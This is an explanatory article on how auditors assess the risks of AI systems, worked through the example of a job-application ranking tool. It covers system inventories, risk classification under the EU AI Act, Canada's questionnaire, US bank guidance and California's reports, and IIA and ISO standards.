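# Risk assessment in audits of AI systems: methods, standards and practice

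## What does an auditor do when assessing the risks of an AI system?

An auditor of an AI system systematically examines evidence about the system, or about the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. The auditor is independent of the work being audited. The practice grew out of accounting and public administration, where auditors check financial statements, spending and compliance with the law. Companies, regulators and parliaments now want similar checks on software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a benefit. The auditor has to work out what could go wrong, how badly and for whom, and then whether the organisation's safeguards work.

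Suppose a company with 5,000 staff buys a system that ranks the 40,000 job applications it receives each year. The company's safeguards are a recruiter who reviews rejections, an annual bias test and a contract with the supplier. Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues point out in *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes* that the European Union's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk.

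### The basic terms

Criteria are the benchmarks against which an auditor compares findings. For the hiring system, they might be discrimination law, the company's own hiring policy and the terms of the supplier contract. An auditor who finds that the system ranks women lower than men for engineering posts needs criteria to judge whether this is a breach. INTOSAI, the international organisation of state audit offices, publishes standards that many of those offices follow. Its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) says that criteria should be relevant, understandable, complete, reliable, objective and available to the audit's readers.

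A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a harmful event. All three of the company's safeguards are controls. The recruiter's review can correct a bad ranking before anyone misses out on a job. The bias test can only detect a pattern that may have gone on for eleven months by then. The contract matters only through what it obliges the supplier to do, such as giving notice before changing the model.

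Evidence is anything that supports the auditor's conclusion, such as records, interviews, test results and the auditor's own observations. INTOSAI requires it to be "sufficient and appropriate", which means there must be enough of it and it must be of the right kind. A recruiter's statement that she reads every rejected application is evidence, but a log of which files she opened and for how long is better evidence.

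Assurance is a conclusion by an independent party that lets others rely on a claim. According to INTOSAI, it requires three parties: the auditor, the party responsible for what is being audited (the auditee), and the intended users of the report. In the hiring case, these could be the company's internal auditors, its personnel department and its board. INTOSAI states that no audit gives absolute assurance; a report can offer "reasonable" assurance or the weaker "limited" assurance.

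### Audits, evaluations and impact assessments

A model evaluation measures a system by feeding it a set of inputs, such as a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and scoring the outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit can involve both. *Audit Cards* (2025), which deals with how to report test results, uses "evaluation" more narrowly, for the test that someone runs on the model during the audit. A score from the CV test becomes an audit result only after an independent person has compared it with a criterion and considered whether the test resembled real use.

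*AI auditing* (2024) allows an auditor to work for the company that built the system, provided that the auditor is operationally separate from the team that engineered it. By the same logic, the company's internal auditors can audit the hiring system, but the personnel managers who chose it and run it cannot. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests calling a product team's check of its own product "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an "audit", though accountants use "assurance" in nearly the opposite sense.

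People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), computer scientists mostly mean a suite of tests on a system's inputs and outputs, while others mean a wider check against norms and regulations. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies "audit" only to the technical part and uses "assurance" for the examination of technology and process together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. A supplier who advertises an "independently audited" product could therefore mean a short run of bias tests or a long inspection of the whole company, so a buyer has to ask what the audit covered.

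An impact assessment is the organisation's own study of how a system may affect people, usually made before use. For the hiring system, it would cover who applies, who might lose out, and what happens to a good candidate whom the system ranks near the bottom. The company writes it to make a decision, and the auditor later reads it as evidence, checking whether it was complete and whether anybody acted on it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* also records "algorithmic risk assessment" as a name for a study of potential harms before launch. This name is confusing because auditors already use "risk assessment" for two different jobs.

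### Two jobs with one name

Auditors can't test everything, so they start with their own risk assessment to decide what to test and how thoroughly. If nine in ten applications are rejected, for example, the recruiter has 36,000 rejections to review a year, or 144 on each of 250 working days. At three minutes each, the reviews would take one recruiter more than seven hours a day. An auditor who works this out early will spend much of the testing time on the review, since the company may be relying on a control that nobody has time to perform. Auditors often formalise such reasoning by combining inherent risk (before any controls), control risk (that the controls fail) and detection risk (that the audit misses the problem).

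Management also assesses the system's risks, and the auditor's other job is to examine that assessment. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, defines risk assessment as identifying and analysing the risks to an organisation's objectives (*Glossary Comparison*, 2024). If the personnel department has rated the hiring system "low risk" because a recruiter reviews rejections, the auditor asks what evidence supports that rating, including whether anyone checked how many rejections the recruiter overturns and whether the assessment covered the version of the system now in use. Management remains responsible for the rating, because an auditor who wrote it could hardly give an independent opinion on it later.

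The auditor's risk assessment and management's own inform each other, and the auditor should use what management knows about its system. But an auditor who copies management's ratings into the audit plan will look least closely at the risks management has most underestimated.

INTOSAI makes a related distinction between two types of engagement. In an attestation engagement, the auditee measures the subject against the criteria and the auditor gathers evidence on the result. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor does the measuring. For the yearly bias test, the auditor would check the company's test in an attestation engagement and run a new one in a direct reporting engagement.

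### Who audits

Internal auditors work for the organisation, as employees or under an outsourcing contract, and give its board and managers assurance and advice. They know the business and can usually get access to records and people, but the organisation they audit also pays them.

Outside firms carry out audits when a customer, an investor or a regulator wants an independent assessment. They may be accountants, certification bodies or specialists in testing AI. Their weakness is limited access. Diakopoulos notes that external auditors can take part before a system goes into use only if the organisation invites them or the law requires it. When a company buys a system from a supplier, even its internal auditors are outsiders to that supplier, and they may depend on the contract to see anything beyond the rankings.

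State audit offices examine public bodies and typically report to parliaments. INTOSAI sorts their work into financial audits, compliance audits, which check whether a body obeys the rules that govern it, and performance audits, which check whether a programme works economically, efficiently and effectively. If a ministry bought the hiring system, a state auditor could examine whether it was lawful or whether it was worth the money. In March 2026, twelve of these offices, including those of Albania and Switzerland, published a joint audit of how prepared their governments were to use AI (SAI Israel, 2026). The audit, which the Israeli office coordinated, did not test particular systems.

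### The three lines and the board

Auditors commonly use the Three Lines Model to describe who is responsible for risk inside an organisation. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a version from 8 July 2026 that names the board as its main audience. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure did not change.

The first line is the people who run the activity and are responsible for its risks day to day, who in the example are the recruiters and their managers. The second line is the specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them, such as a compliance or data protection team. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance on the work of the other two and makes no management decisions.

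The board is the organisation's highest governing body and often acts through an audit committee. It needs reliable information about risk to hold executives to account. Internal audit reports to the board so that a head of personnel, for example, cannot suppress an awkward finding. The head of internal audit sometimes takes on second-line duties as well, in which case the IIA calls for safeguards to protect the auditors' independence.

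*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the three lines model to organisations that provide AI. The department that develops and operates the system is the first line, and auditors also assess whether the three lines work. The approach fits less well when a company buys its AI, because the people who built the ranking model work for the supplier, outside all three of the company's lines, and are connected to the company mainly by the contract. The bias test raises a similar problem, because whether the recruitment team (the first line) or the supplier runs it, the tester is checking its own work.

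### One audit from planning to follow-up

Auditors divide the work up in different ways, but an internal audit of the hiring system would go roughly like this.

1. The auditor gathers the basic facts: which posts the system covers, which version is running, who answers for it. Recruiters are worth talking to as well as managers, because they know how far they follow the ranking in practice.
2. The auditor assesses the risks and uses the result to set the scope, choose the criteria and write a work programme, which lists the tests and who will do them.
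3. Next come the documents. The auditor reads the supplier contract, the latest bias test, any impact assessment and management's own risk assessment, and checks that they describe the system now in use and not the one that the company bought two years ago.
4. The auditor tests the controls. For the recruiter's review, this could mean drawing a sample of rejected applications and looking for signs that a person read them. A reviewer who has overturned none of several thousand rejections may be agreeing with a very good system, or may be clicking "confirm".
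5. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria and reports. In the IIA's terms each gap between the two is a finding, and the conclusion is a professional judgement on the findings taken together. The personnel department gets a chance to correct factual errors first. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for audits of AI developers, so long as the auditee gains no undue influence over the conclusions. Managers then commit to fixes, with names and dates.
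6. Some months later the auditor comes back to see whether the fixes happened and whether they work. Managers can easily show a new written instruction to recruiters. To find out whether recruiters behave differently, the auditor has to draw another sample.

### Why AI is harder to audit than ordinary software

An auditor can read the rules written into a payroll program, recompute a few hundred payslips and be fairly confident about the rest. The UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* contrasts such traditional algorithms, whose basis is usually transparent, with machine learning models, which derive their rules from data, often in a form that people struggle to interpret. For example, a model that ranks job applicants may have learned a preference from a company's past hiring decisions that isn't visible in its code. The auditor has to infer that preference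 from the model's behaviour, and tests provide little evidence about kinds of applicant they didn't include. The National Audit Office also warns that developers tend to optimise a few numerical measures of performance and neglect legal compliance and fairness, so a supplier's accuracy figure, even if correct, may not show whether the model is lawful or fair.

Systems built on language models can also give different answers to the same input. Even when a ranking is repeatable, a CV's position depends on the others in the pool, so the same CV might come 30th in a quiet week and 300th in a busy one. Recomputing a single result therefore proves much less than recomputing a payslip does, and the auditor needs to run the system repeatedly and analyse the results statistically.

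The supplier can also change the model while the company changes nothing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They are writing about the most capable models, and a hiring tool may change more slowly, but a bias test in January is weak evidence about a model the supplier installs in March. The National Audit Office saw a related risk that public bodies without the skills to build such models may take one on from a supplier without understanding how to maintain it or keep it within the law.

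The people most at risk from the hiring system are also outside the company. A worker with a wrong payslip complains, but an applicant whom the system wrongly ranks last gets a standard rejection and has no reason to suspect an error, so the auditor can learn almost nothing from a low number of complaints. Management's risk assessment may miss the harm too. The IIA defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, so an unfair rejection counts only if fair or lawful hiring is one of the company's objectives. Diakopoulos adds that some harms become visible only over a long period, which makes them hard for any audit to catch.

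## How are AI systems found and sorted by risk?

An auditor can assess only known systems, so the work starts with the system inventory, the organisation's list of the AI systems it builds, buys or uses. A useful entry gives the system's owner, supplier and version, the decision it feeds into, the people it affects and the date it went into use. Auditors worry more about systems the organisation overlooks than about ones like the ranking system in the hiring example, which the company would readily list because the personnel department pays for it and recruiters use it every day.

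### Testing whether the inventory is complete

An auditor who compares a sample of inventory entries with the actual systems will learn whether those entries are accurate, but not which systems are missing. To find missing systems, the auditor has to start from records kept for other purposes and check whether each AI product in them appears in the inventory.

An auditor can begin with procurement records, searching contracts, invoices and renewals for known AI suppliers and for words such as "scoring", "matching" or "assistant". The search should also cover staff expense claims, because a $20 monthly subscription rarely goes through the purchasing department. Network logs show which outside services the organisation's computers connect to, so the auditor should ask about any regular traffic from the personnel department to a language-model provider. Cloud bills can reveal software that the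 organisation's own developers have built on someone else's model.

Interviews reveal some AI use that leaves no record. Asking a recruiter to go through yesterday's work step by step reveals more than asking "Do you use AI?", because people who work with a fraud score or a ranking often don't think of it as AI.

Comparing two incomplete sources also gives a rough estimate of how many systems both have missed. Suppose procurement records list 40 AI systems and network logs show 30, with 20 appearing in both. The logs include half of the systems in the procurement records. If they also include half of all systems, the total is about 60. The two sources together have found 50, so about 10 are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. The method assumes that systems missing from one source are no more likely than others to be missing from the second. Usually they are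 more likely, so the real total is probably above 60.

An auditor who checks purchasing records and network traffic can still miss AI inside bought software. The supplier of a personnel package can add a ranking feature in a routine update, while the company keeps the same contract, pays the same invoice and connects to the same supplier. The auditor therefore has to ask suppliers which AI features their products contain, then check the settings to see which ones are on. Those settings can affect whether a system is listed as high-risk. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), a yearly report to the state legislature, describes how the California Science Center first reported a product called Avigilon Control Center as high-risk and then withdrew it, partly because the automated decision features were disabled. An auditor would want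 to know who can switch those features on, and whether anyone would update the inventory afterwards.

Unapproved use by staff is even harder to find. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot on her own phone, using her own account, leaves nothing in the company's records, and she may not admit it if she expects trouble. Anonymous surveys help a little. Such use can also add to the company's legal duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that a company can take on the duties of a provider (the business that develops a system or sells it under its own name) by changing a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. It is doubtful that one recruiter's private use would count, but a whole team's use with a manager's knowledge is more likely to.

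### From the inventory to the audit plan

The professional standards for internal auditors call for an audit plan based on risk, and the inventory lists the systems the plan could cover. Suppose the company's inventory has 80 systems and its auditors have 2,000 hours a year for AI. An equal split gives each system 25 hours, enough to read the contract and the latest test report but little else.

A risk-based plan might instead give 150 hours to each of the eight systems that could do the most harm, for a total of 1,200 hours. Auditors could review another 22 systems over three years, about seven a year at 60 hours each. The remaining 50 would share 100 hours, enough for a quick look at ten. That leaves 280 hours for systems that appear during the year or change unexpectedly.

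The risk class that a law or policy gives a system is only one input to this ranking. The auditor would also consider how many people the system affects, when it was last audited, what the auditors found, and whether the supplier has replaced the model since. A medium-risk system with a new model and no human review may deserve audit time more than a high-risk one that passed a thorough audit last spring. Still, most audit plans rely heavily on the class, so it matters how the organisation determined it.

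### The EU AI Act: sorting by use

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by purpose, so the same software can fall into different classes when it is used for different jobs. The software must first meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which depends on whether it infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. According to the European Commission's draft, this definition leaves out some automated decision-making software. A keyword filter with hand-written rules, for example, may not qualify.

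**Prohibited practices.** Article 5 bans a few uses, including social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, inferring people's emotions at work or in education. An add-on to the hiring system that inferred applicants' emotions from interview videos could fall under the ban on inferring emotions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual, realistic intimate images of identifiable people.

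**High-risk systems.** Article 6 classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment before sale. In the second, the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The hiring system falls under employment.

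Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must do one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
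- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format could plausibly use it. The ranking system has a weaker case, because scoring applicants on their likely suitability looks very much like profiling, even if the supplier argues that ranking only prepares for the recruiter's decision. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that the exemption offers employers "limited relief". The recruiter's review doesn't change much either, because a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

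The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act require, among other things, that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot and that providers mark synthetic images, audio, video and text. These duties would apply to a chatbot that answers applicants' questions about a vacancy, and they can also apply to high-risk systems. The Act sets few specific duties for most other systems, such as spam filters.

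The Omnibus moved several dates, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The timetable is now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application, which covers the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions; also the deadline for marking synthetic content from generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
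| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The hiring system therefore fits the high-risk class today, but the high-risk requirements don't apply yet. Even after December 2027, they will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's preamble, one unit lawfully sold before the deadline covers later copies of the same type and model. A supplier could therefore still sell an unchanged 2026 hiring tool to new private customers in 2029 without meeting the requirements. To determine which rules apply, an auditor needs to know when the supplier first sold the model in the EU and what it has redesigned since, but inventories often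 lack this information.

The provider decides the system's risk class, under the supervision of national authorities, and the decision depends heavily on how the provider describes the product. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the instructions, sales material and technical documentation together determine the intended purpose. A provider can't rule out hiring as an intended purpose in its terms of service if its brochure shows the product sorting CVs, so the auditor should keep the brochure. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

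### Canada's questionnaire: adding up points

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire that federal departments must use to score their automated decision systems. Sixty-five questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, the impact on people and the data. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, data quality checks, privacy measures and ways to appeal.

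The safeguards count only if they earn at least 80% of their maximum, which works out at 62 points. In that case the department deducts 15% from its risk score; with 61 points it deducts nothing. The resulting percentage gives the level:

| Level | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to no impact |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate impact |
| III | 51–75% | High impact |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high impact |

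The level then determines some of the department's duties, such as the type of peer review and how much humans must be involved in decisions.

Suppose the job-application system scored 95 out of 169 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. With 62 points for safeguards, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II. The ranking software is the same in both cases, and so is the harm to a good applicant if the safeguards fail. An auditor would look closely at the last few safeguard points, since a single doubtful "yes" can change the system's level.

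Because points are added up, the level also reflects how complicated a project is, not only how badly it could hurt somebody. Questions about impact carry at most 52 points and the one about the type of decision 8, while questions about data carry 55. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and decision, and no points elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, and land at Level II, "moderate impact". No real project would answer like that, because a system with severe effects on people nearly always uses personal data and so scores points on the data questions.

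The instruction on missing information is the weakest part of the scheme. The Government of Canada tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that never checked how its system performs for disabled applicants may therefore get a better rating than one that checked and found a problem. The auditor can correct for this by rescoring the unknown answers with the highest option and seeing whether the level changes. If it does, the department needs to find out the real answers.

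Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, then publish the final result. They have to update it when the system's functions or scope change. An advantage of this process is that outsiders can compare the published answers with the system in use. The government offers the questionnaire under an open licence, so the private company in the hiring example could use it voluntarily.

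### US bank guidance: sorting by materiality

Large American banks have kept inventories of their statistical models for years, and their supervisors have published guidance on managing the risks. The current version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which it issued with two other bank regulators on 17 April. It replaced SR 11-7, the general guidance from 2011, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. With *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

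SR 26-2 sorts models by materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for, and models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher. A bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it, monitor it and watch for changes that could make it material. Material models call for more rigorous oversight.

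The guidance then combines materiality with "inherent risk", by which it means the complexity of the model, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Auditors ordinarily use that term for the risk before any controls, so they and the guidance's users can easily misunderstand each other. The Federal Reserve also asks banks to consider risk in aggregate, for instance where several models depend on the same data. The inventory should show such links, because five products from five suppliers may look like separate risks even when they all run on one model.

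A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion is defensible because much of the guidance involves comparing a model's estimates with later outcomes, which works for a loan default model but is hard to do for software that drafts letters.

The gap makes auditing harder, though. An auditor can compare a bank's statistical credit model with the principles in SR 26-2. But if an AI agent reads a borrower's documents and drafts the lending decision, the guidance provides no criteria, and the footnote refers the bank to its own governance practices. The auditor then has only the bank's own policy to audit against, and that policy may lack detail. A bank that lists only what SR 26-2 defines as a model may also have no central list of its generative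 systems for the auditor to sample from.

Mixed systems are even harder to handle. Suppose a language model reads income figures from payslips and passes them to a conventional scoring model. The guidance covers the score and touches on the inputs through data quality, but it excludes the language model, even though that model's mistakes could cause a wrong refusal. An auditor would do better to treat the whole chain as one system. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

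The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say that failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. An internal auditor can still use the guidance as criteria if the bank has adopted it as policy.

### The job-application system under each scheme

Suppose the company is a large bank with offices in Europe and the United States, and it tries all three methods on the same hiring system.

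| Scheme | What decides the class | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The intended use | High-risk |
| Canada's questionnaire | The total of points | Level III at 95 points, or Level II with enough safeguards |
| SR 26-2 | Exposure and purpose | Probably low materiality; out of scope if the system is generative |

The EU and US results differ mostly because the two sets of rules cover different harms. The AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an unfair rejection counts even if the bank never notices it. The US guidance, SR 26-2, defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A wrongly rejected applicant costs the bank little unless she sues, and a hiring tool affects no loan portfolio. The same bank inventory could therefore reasonably list the hiring tool as immaterial under the US guidance and high-risk under the AI Act.

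The risk class also depends on the technology, most of all in the US guidance. Under SR 26-2, a ranking from hand-written rules is not a model, a statistical ranking is a model but perhaps an immaterial one, and a ranking by a language model probably falls under the exclusion for generative AI. Yet an applicant ranked at the bottom is equally unlikely to get an interview in all three cases. An organisation that works under several schemes should record each class separately, and its auditors would be wise to plan around the highest.

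### How consistently do people classify systems?

A risk class is useful for planning only if different people would assign it from the same facts. In an early test, appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 systems under the drafts of the AI Act. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reports that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear. Depending on how the unclear cases fell, the high-risk share could have been anything from 18% to 58%, a range too wide to be of much use to a company planning its compliance budget.

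The result is old, and the final Act differs from the drafts. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which grew out of this work and later held 641 systems, warns that the analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption. It also notes that most of the systems were industrial, that the data lean towards Germany and the EU, and that some cases were unclear because too little was known about the system. Better documentation would settle those cases, but not the ones in which the law itself was vague.

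The appliedAI Institute for Europe's newer study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, looks more encouraging. It tried to classify the riskiest use of AI at each of 628 German startups, and could not reach a conclusion for 69 of them, or 11%. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. Depending on how the unclear cases would be classified, between 23% and 34% of all 628 were high-risk, a much narrower range than in 2023. A clearer law can't be credited with all of the change, because the startups are a different group from the earlier industrial systems, and the researchers used a language model to help with the classification before checking the results by hand.

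Two lawyers can each be confident about a system's risk class and still disagree, so a low share of unclear cases does not mean that people agree. To measure agreement, an auditor can have two people classify the same systems independently and then correct for chance. If each calls 20% of systems high-risk at random, they will agree on 68% of them (4% where both say high-risk and 64% where neither does). Agreement on 90% therefore covers only about two-thirds of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. Statisticians call this fraction Cohen's kappa.

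A 2023 California law requires state agencies to report systems that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, for example on employment, education or criminal justice. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) recorded that 198 of 204 agencies had replied for the first inventory and that none had reported a high-risk system.

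This was hard to believe because, as the news organisation CalMatters (2025) pointed out, the prison system used an algorithm called COMPAS to give inmates recidivism scores. The state's employment department had also used fraud scores when it paused benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays. About 600,000 of their claims later proved legitimate. The state's chief technology officer told CalMatters that interpreting the law was up to the agencies and that "we rely on those departments to accurately report that information up".

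The answer had changed a year later, when the California Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies and listed six high-risk systems in use, including COMPAS and a fraud-detection system for unemployment claims. It also listed one system in development and one abandoned trial. The legal definition had not changed, and according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the prison system had already used COMPAS for at least a decade.

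The abandoned trial is similar to the hiring example. One California State University campus had been developing a customised chatbot to help identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications, but stopped in October 2025. The university listed human review as a safeguard but still classed the chatbot as high-risk. A head office could also easily miss a small trial on a single campus.

The department credited the change to closer checking, including meetings with agencies. Staff asked agencies that had reported high-risk systems whether the features were in use and whether the output materially affected people. Six agencies then withdrew seven systems, including a traffic research tool and cybersecurity software. Agencies could add a system after the deadline, but the department describes no comparable follow-up with those that had reported nothing. This kind of check is much better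 at removing entries that don't belong than at finding missing ones. KPBS noted that the report also left out the university's ChatGPT contract and a state assistant called Poppy, which may or may not be high-risk, depending on how staff use them.

### Should organisations classify their own systems?

Under all of these schemes, whoever first classifies a system has an interest in the result. Providers do it under the AI Act, departments in Canada, agencies in California and banks under SR 26-2. Critics of self-classification argue that this encourages under-reporting, because a high class brings much more paperwork and scrutiny than a low one, and an inspector is unlikely to visit a system that nobody has reported. A dishonest organisation can therefore save itself work by under-reporting, and an honest one that does so by mistake has little incentive to notice.

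California's first report is consistent with this argument, but it doesn't prove that anyone acted in bad faith. In the second year, agencies put forward 15 systems and withdrew seven of them, so nearly half of the entries erred on the side of caution. Agencies trying to hide systems would be unlikely to do that. Confusion about the definition explains a good deal, and clearer examples would reduce it, but they wouldn't help with an agency that prefers not to look for its systems.

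Self-classification is defended mainly on cost. The organisation knows its systems best, and an outside body would need a large staff to classify them all. Full assessments are more expensive still. CalMatters reported that legislative staff, studying a bill to make California agencies assess the risks of such algorithms, had put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Sorting systems into classes lets auditors spend their limited hours on systems that can deprive people of a job or a benefit, such as a hiring system, rather than on a spam filter.

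This defence works only if somebody checks the lowest class. The AI Act partly supports such checks by requiring providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption to document their reasoning before the system goes on the market and to show it to authorities on request. The Omnibus kept the duty to register these systems in a public EU database but reduced the detail required. But a provider that decides its product isn't an Annex III system at all leaves no such record.

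Internal auditors can check the classifications with little effort by reclassifying a random sample of the systems in the lowest risk class. Suppose that class contains 100 systems and five of them belong in a higher one. A random sample of 20 has about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. The sample could miss them all, but finding even one error would justify a wider search. The people who fill in the classification forms would also know that someone might check their answers.

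## Which standards tell auditors what to look for?

Once an auditor has picked a system to examine, they need criteria for judging it. For a hiring system, these might cover how often the company should test for bias and how carefully a recruiter should read a rejected application. The label "high-risk" doesn't settle such questions, so the system's risk class is of limited use at this stage. Many of the criteria come from a few standards and guides.

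Some of these documents govern the auditor's own work, while others govern how an organisation manages its AI. Requirements use "shall" or "must", and an auditor can report a failure to meet one as a finding. Recommendations use "should", and an organisation can depart from them without breaching the standard. But if a company copies a recommendation into its own policy, the auditor can hold managers to it.

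### The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) apply to anyone who provides internal audit services, including outside contractors, but not to the personnel department that runs the hiring system. Each standard uses "must" for requirements and "should" or "may" for advice. If auditors can't meet a requirement, the head of internal audit has to document why and what the auditors did instead.

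Standard 9.4 requires the head of internal audit to base the audit plan on a documented assessment of the organisation's strategies, objectives and risks, repeated at least once a year. The plan must consider IT governance, fraud, compliance and ethics programmes and "other high-risk areas". The list doesn't name AI, so whether the plan includes the hiring system depends on how the auditors rate its risk. If they rate it high-risk and still leave it out, the head of internal audit must explain why to the board and senior management. This may be the document's most useful rule for AI, because it puts any decision not to audit a high-risk system on record.

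In its advice on Standard 9.4, the IIA says auditors should rely on management's information about risks only if they have concluded that the organisation's risk management works. But it accepts that auditors who lack the resources to assess every risk each year, such as a team with 2,000 hours for 80 AI systems, may need to rely more on management's assessments.

Standard 13.2 covers the risk assessment within a single audit. Auditors must learn how the activity is supposed to work, identify the significant risks to its objectives, consider fraud and decide which risks to examine first. If an earlier audit already identified the risks, the auditors need only review and update the old assessment. This is sensible for payroll but suits AI badly. If a supplier has replaced a hiring model since the last audit, the old assessment may describe a different product, so auditors should begin the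 update by checking the version number.

Under Standard 13.4, auditors must judge whether the board and management have set adequate criteria for the activity. If so, auditors must use them. Otherwise, they must identify better ones in discussion with the board or management. The IIA doesn't specify what the criteria should contain, so an auditor can follow the Standards fully and still not know what a good bias test looks like.

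### Is there a mandatory requirement on AI?

The IIA's second set of binding rules, the *Topical Requirements*, could in principle fill this gap. They set a minimum for audits of particular subjects. They apply whenever an assurance engagement includes one of those subjects, but they don't oblige anyone to audit it. IIA Switzerland's *Topical Requirements* (2026), a white paper from July, describes the approach as "comply or explain". Auditors can leave out a requirement that doesn't fit, or spread the requirements over several years, if they document their reasons well enough for an outsider to follow.

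None of these requirements covers AI. The one on cybersecurity took effect in February 2026 and the one on third parties in September. The requirement on organisational behaviour takes effect on 15 December 2026 and the one on organisational resilience in April 2027. *IPPF Update* (Seeuws, 2026), a presentation by the IIA's vice president for standards, lists the consultations planned for the year, which cover bribery and corruption, talent management, and fraud risk, but not AI.

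The omission looks deliberate. The IIA states that it doesn't design Topical Requirements for emerging topics, and IIA Switzerland reports that subjects marked "emerging" on the IIA's radar are not currently becoming requirements. This makes some sense, since a requirement usually takes effect a year after publication and could be out of date by then. But *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions already include AI assessments in their audit plans. Without a shared minimum standard, those assessments may differ widely.

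The existing requirements apply to the hiring system indirectly. Its supplier is a third party and may hold the personal data of 40,000 applicants a year, so an auditor who considers those risks material would have to apply the requirements on third parties and cybersecurity. The audit could then thoroughly cover the contract and data protection without examining whether the ranking is fair.

The IIA's guidance on AI is voluntary. The IIA (2024) describes its *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* as practical guidance on AI governance, management and auditing. It includes a checklist for a first look at how an organisation uses AI, and auditors are supposed to adapt the checklist. The suggested uses range from evaluating controls over data and algorithms to helping management develop AI policies. Auditors should be careful about helping to develop policies they may later have to audit.

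IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) reports that the IIA has since added questionnaires for management, risk managers, audit committees and boards. An auditor could ask managers and the board the same questions and compare their answers. If the board believes that a person decides on every rejection, but the head of recruitment describes someone quickly confirming the system's decision, the auditor has found a discrepancy before reviewing any files.

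### ISO/IEC 42001 and its companions

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which it runs its AI. The standard comes from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, and any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt it. It binds a company that promises conformity in a contract or seeks certification. Its requirements use "shall", so an auditor can check them one by one.

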